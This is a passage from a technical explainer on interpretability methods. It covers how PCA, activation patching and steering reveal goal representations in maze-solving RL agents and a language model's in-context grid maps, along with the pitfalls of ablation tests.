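| 1 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.32 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 0.23 |

Excluding bumps, these values range from 1.20 to 1.90, a span of 0.70. The agent's choice of action depends only on the difference in value between a step towards the goal and a step away from it. That difference is about a third of the span and hardly changes with distance.

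PCA puts whatever varies most first, which in this example is the distance to the goal. The agent is in the middle of a long corridor, with possible goals one to ten steps away on either side, and the rewards are the same as before but without discounting. For a goal $d$ steps to the right, "right" is worth $2-0.1d$ and "left" is worth $2-0.1(d+2)$, and for a goal on the left the two values are swapped. Over the 20 goals, PCA of these two values gives PC1 for their sum, which shows how far away the goal is and has 89% of the variance, and PC2 for their difference, which shows which side the goal is on and has 11%. If the analyst sets every PC1 score to the average, the agent still makes the correct move for all 20 goals. Doing the same to PC2 makes "left" and "right" equal in value for every goal, so the agent has no basis for choosing.

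The last hidden layer of a network allows a similar calculation. Suppose the preference for one action over another is $w^{\top}h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the activity of the layer and $w$ a list of weights. With $a_k$ for the direction of component $k$ and $\lambda_k$ for its variance, the preference has the variance

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,(w^{\top}a_k)^2.$$

A component with a hundredth of PC1's variance therefore contributes as much as PC1 if its $w^{\top}a_k$ is ten times as large. In the corridor, $w$ is (1, −1), and PC1 contributes nothing because its two loadings are equal. Activity in earlier layers passes through nonlinear steps before it affects an action, so no such formula applies and the analyst has to run the network with altered activity.

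### Simple features take more variance

Distance dominates the corridor because of how the rewards add up. Training can produce a similar imbalance between pieces of information that matter equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The answer to the easy question is one entry of the list, and the answer to the hard one is whether four other entries add up to an odd number. The trained network got both right on every list in a held-out test set, and it computed both from the same last hidden layer.

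*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that layer, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, one for each possible easy answer, and no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got every easy answer right but could only guess at the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance. Adding more easy questions pushed the hard answer into later components, and it eventually disappeared from t-SNE plots too.

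Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two causes. First, the network learns the easy answer earlier, and features that it learns earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Second, the network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity, so the feature's variance spreads over more directions. When one feature was present in 10% of the training examples and an equally difficult one in 50%, the rarer feature also took up less variance.

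They then showed that the network used both directions. For each question, they estimated the difference in activity between the two answers and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer to that question on every list. The other answer changed only when they made extremely large changes along the hard direction. The hard answer flipped after a much smaller change than the easy one did, so low variance can make a feature easier to tamper with.

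The bias does not always favour simple features. In image networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, shape took up more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Correcting for the bias therefore requires knowing which features it favours in the particular network. Giving every component equal weight would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that in a network with two such outputs, all but two dimensions of the hidden layer must be irrelevant to the outputs, and many of the low-variance dimensions contain only noise.

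In a maze, the goal's column and row are simple features if the input shows them. Whether a wall blocks the way is a more complex feature, because it depends on the wall, the goal and the agent's cell together. Goals could well dominate the leading components of a deep agent even if it took walls into account as reliably as it did goals.

### An instruction component in MemoryDT

Researchers extracted a principal component from one reinforcement-learning agent, MemoryDT, and then changed it. MemoryDT is a decision transformer, a network that learns from recordings of other agents to predict the next action, given a target reward. At the start of each episode it sees a key or a ball, called the instruction. It then has to walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) examines how the network encodes its observations.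 The network has a learned vector of 256 numbers for each object at each position, and it adds up the vectors of everything in view.

PCA of the vectors was not informative at first. Bloom and Bailey then compared the vectors' directions, found groups that pointed in the same or opposite directions, and ran PCA on just one group: keys and balls at positions where the agent might see the instruction. PC1 accounted for 60% of the variance in this group and separated keys from balls at every position. They had chosen the group with the instruction in mind, which they acknowledge steers PCA towards the expected feature, so the plot alone would be weak evidence.

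If the network detects the instruction along PC1 wherever the object is, two extra balls in the first observation should cancel a key. Bloom and Bailey tested this at the point where the agent has to turn. They measured how much the agent's preference for left over right changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the same change as replacing the key with a ball. Adding two objects scored 0.92 at best and mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. It shifted PC1 less than an actual replacement did, which may explain why the scores fell below 1.

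Adding a single object had less predictable effects. If the effects of the two objects in a pair added up, each object alone should have produced about half of the pair's effect. This happened in only about half of the cases. In one layout, a key at one position produced 43% of the pair's effect, and a key at the other position produced 3%.

Bloom and Bailey also changed the PC1 coordinate directly, without adding objects. The preference for left or right followed nearly the same curve as before, which is good evidence that the added objects had affected the preference through this component. In one combination of target layout and requested reward, however, the agent kept its preference even when the sign of PC1 changed. The component influences the choice, but the agent does not always combine it correctly with the positions of the targets. PC2 of the same group had no clear meaning. Bloom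 and Bailey suspect this is because PCA makes components perpendicular, and the network's own features need not be.

### Eleven channels for the cheese

The first layer of the Procgen maze agent shows the walls because the input image does, and a goal signal appears about halfway through the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a version trained with the cheese always in the top right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. So even when the network represents the cheese's position, the agent acts on it only in some mazes.

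Mini and colleagues visually inspected 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activity, and found 11 with high activity at the cheese's location. PCA might have missed these channels. If each row of the data is one maze, cheese in distant places produces activity in different columns, so the variance due to the goal would spread over many components, as the variance due to unrelated walls does.

To test the channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Over 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Cheese in a new place often lies in the same direction, so the 40% should not be judged against a maximum of 100%. The 11% shows that the channels carry something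 besides the cheese's position.

A second measure is less favourable. Here the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Replaced channels | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters in the first row and not in the second, but most of the effect occurs even when the cheese doesn't move. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than expected. They note that the average could reflect many tiny changes or a few decisive ones, and that most squares in a maze without loops offer little choice.

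Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in channel 55, to 5.5 by hand often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The measure of success was the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the correct moves on the direct path to a target square. In 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 over all squares for the single edit and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels. These are per-move figures, so the chance of completing a whole path is much lower. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.647 completes a direct ten-step path 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 it does so 2.6% of the time, though it may still reach the target by a detour.

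Steering worked worst for squares far from the path between the start and the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels.

The researchers also made a cheese vector by subtracting the layer's activity for a maze without cheese from its activity for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the layer's activity made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, often as though the cheese were invisible. Adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner worked only when they added it. The cheese vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. If the goal's influence followed a single straight axis, adding and subtracting the vector would have opposite effects, and one vector would work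 for all cheese positions.

### A map in a language model: mechanism or by-product?

In 2026, several researchers disagreed about whether language models use a map that PCA reveals. These models learned to predict text and are not reinforcement-learning agents, and the task has no goal or reward. But the map resembles those from maze agents, and the researchers tested it more thoroughly.

In the original experiment, Llama-3.1-8B reads a long list of words, such as "apple bird milk sand". Each word stands for a cell of a 4×4 grid, and the list records a random walk on that grid. After about 1,000 words, the model puts roughly 90% of its probability on neighbours of the last word. If one averages the activity in a late layer for each word, the first two components show the grid. The original researchers took this as a sign that the model first learns the grid's structure and then uses it to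 predict.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler account. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, copy information about the previous word into the current position. Others, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what followed. Together they can predict "bird" after "apple" without a map, because "bird" has followed "apple" before. The map appears because the previous word in the walk is always a neighbour, so each word's average activity mixes with that of its neighbours.

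Arditi demonstrates the mixing with random vectors. Adding the neighbours' average to each vector just once is enough to make the grid appear in a PCA plot. Like the successor representation, mixing gives more weight to patterns that vary slowly from cell to cell. For a ring of 16 cells whose vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, one round of mixing raises the first two components' share of the variance from 13% to 37% and places the cells in a circle.

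Switching off heads in the real model gave mixed support. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Removing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. Arditi concedes that simple addition is a crude model of what a head does, and that it does not explain why the grid appears only after many words when the previous-token heads are active from the start.

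Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026) removed the map itself, which none of these tests did. Ransome took the two leading components from each of ten random walks on the same grid, combined them into three directions and deleted those directions from the activity. The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. With 32 copying heads already removed, removing the map as well lowered it from 28% to 20%, close to the 18.8% that guessing would give. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how those heads help the model, but not all of it.

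This shows that the model uses the directions, but not what it uses them for. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of the activity's variance on average, so deleting them is a weak comparison. Deleting three other directions with as much variance as the map would be fairer. The model could also use the directions without using the map. At any one position, they may indicate only which word came before, and the layout of the grid appears only when the analyst averages over many positions.

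Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words that alternated between stretches from a grid and stretches from a ring, both made of the same 16 words. They report that both layouts appeared at once, in perpendicular sets of components, and argue that copying word pairs would have produced a single blend. Their numerical measure is less convincing, because it should fall as neighbouring words become more alike, but it rose from 0.785 with a short list to 0.828 with 1,400 words.

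Another experiment changed the model's activity during new ring walks by adding five times the average difference in activity between grid and ring walks. The model's preference moved 45% of the way from the ring's neighbours to the grid's. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors from shuffled labels. These are the right controls, and they show that the average difference carries information about which graph the walk is on.

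Kowalyshyn and colleagues also replaced the activity at the last word of a ring walk with activity from a grid walk. In late layers this transferred nearly all of the preference, but a replacement after the last layer must do so, because the prediction then depends only on the inserted activity. The replacement also made the model favour grid neighbours that had never followed each other in the ring walk. The model could still have been copying, because the inserted activity came from a long grid walk in which those pairs had probably occurred. They conclude that the model both copies pairs and represents the graph.

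The model may not be able to use the map for anything else. Lepori and colleagues gave four open models a random walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "name the word two cells further down". The models' activity reflected the layout of the grid, yet accuracy on a 4×4 grid was only about 40%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The layout was also weaker in the activity for the example words than for the walk, and Lepori and colleagues call the representations "largely inert".

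The dispute applies to Fang and Rajan's transformer. Its context also lists moves between neighbouring cells, so mixing could have produced its map of the 5×5 grid. The linear decoders would have worked whether or not the agent used that map. A direct test would move a queried cell to another place on the map and check whether the agent picks the action that suits the new place.

### When removing a component changes nothing

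If an analyst removes a goal component from one layer of an agent and the agent still reaches every goal, the agent can do those tasks without the component at that layer. It may still use the component when it is present.

When removing something the agent uses changes no decision, the most common reason is that the network holds a second copy of the same information. Suppose two hidden units both have activity 1 when the goal is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and the agent goes right if their sum is positive. Setting either unit to zero changes no decision, although the agent uses both. Setting one of them to −3 sends the agent left even when the goal is on the right. This shows that the unit matters, but it also outweighs the other unit. Lampinen and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that such strong interventions can make one of several mechanisms look like the only one.

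PCA has an advantage here because the two units always vary together and so form a single component, and removing that component removes both copies. This works only for copies in the recorded layer that vary in proportion to each other. The Procgen agent evidently tracks the cheese outside the 11 channels, and the CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after researchers removed the buzzsaw direction.

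A recurrent agent can also restore a component after the analyst removes it. If the goal is visible, the next observation supplies its position again, so the analyst has to remove the component at every step.

If the test is too easy, removing a component may not reveal that the agent uses it. Removal usually means setting the component's score to its average, which changes little on tasks where the score was already average. If all the test goals require the same first move, the agent will make that move whatever happens to the goal signal. Looking only at the chosen action can also hide an effect. In the 4×4 mazes, an edit that shrinks the gap between two moves from 0.23 to 0.05 leaves the choice unchanged, so it is better to measure the Q-values or action probabilities.

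If the agent gets lost after a component is removed, that does not prove it was using the component. The edit may have pushed the activity into a range that never occurred in training, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the component's score with the one for another goal is a more informative test, because an agent that uses the component to find its goal should then walk to that other goal rather than just get lost.

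If removing a component has no effect, that is much stronger evidence that the agent doesn't use it when the analyst has shown that the test can detect an effect. Bloom and Bailey did this in MemoryDT by replacing the key with a ball. In a maze, the analyst could first swap the whole layer's activity between two tasks with different goals and confirm that the agent changes course. If it does, but removing the goal component at every step doesn't change the action probabilities, the agent probably gets the goal's position from other directions in that layer.
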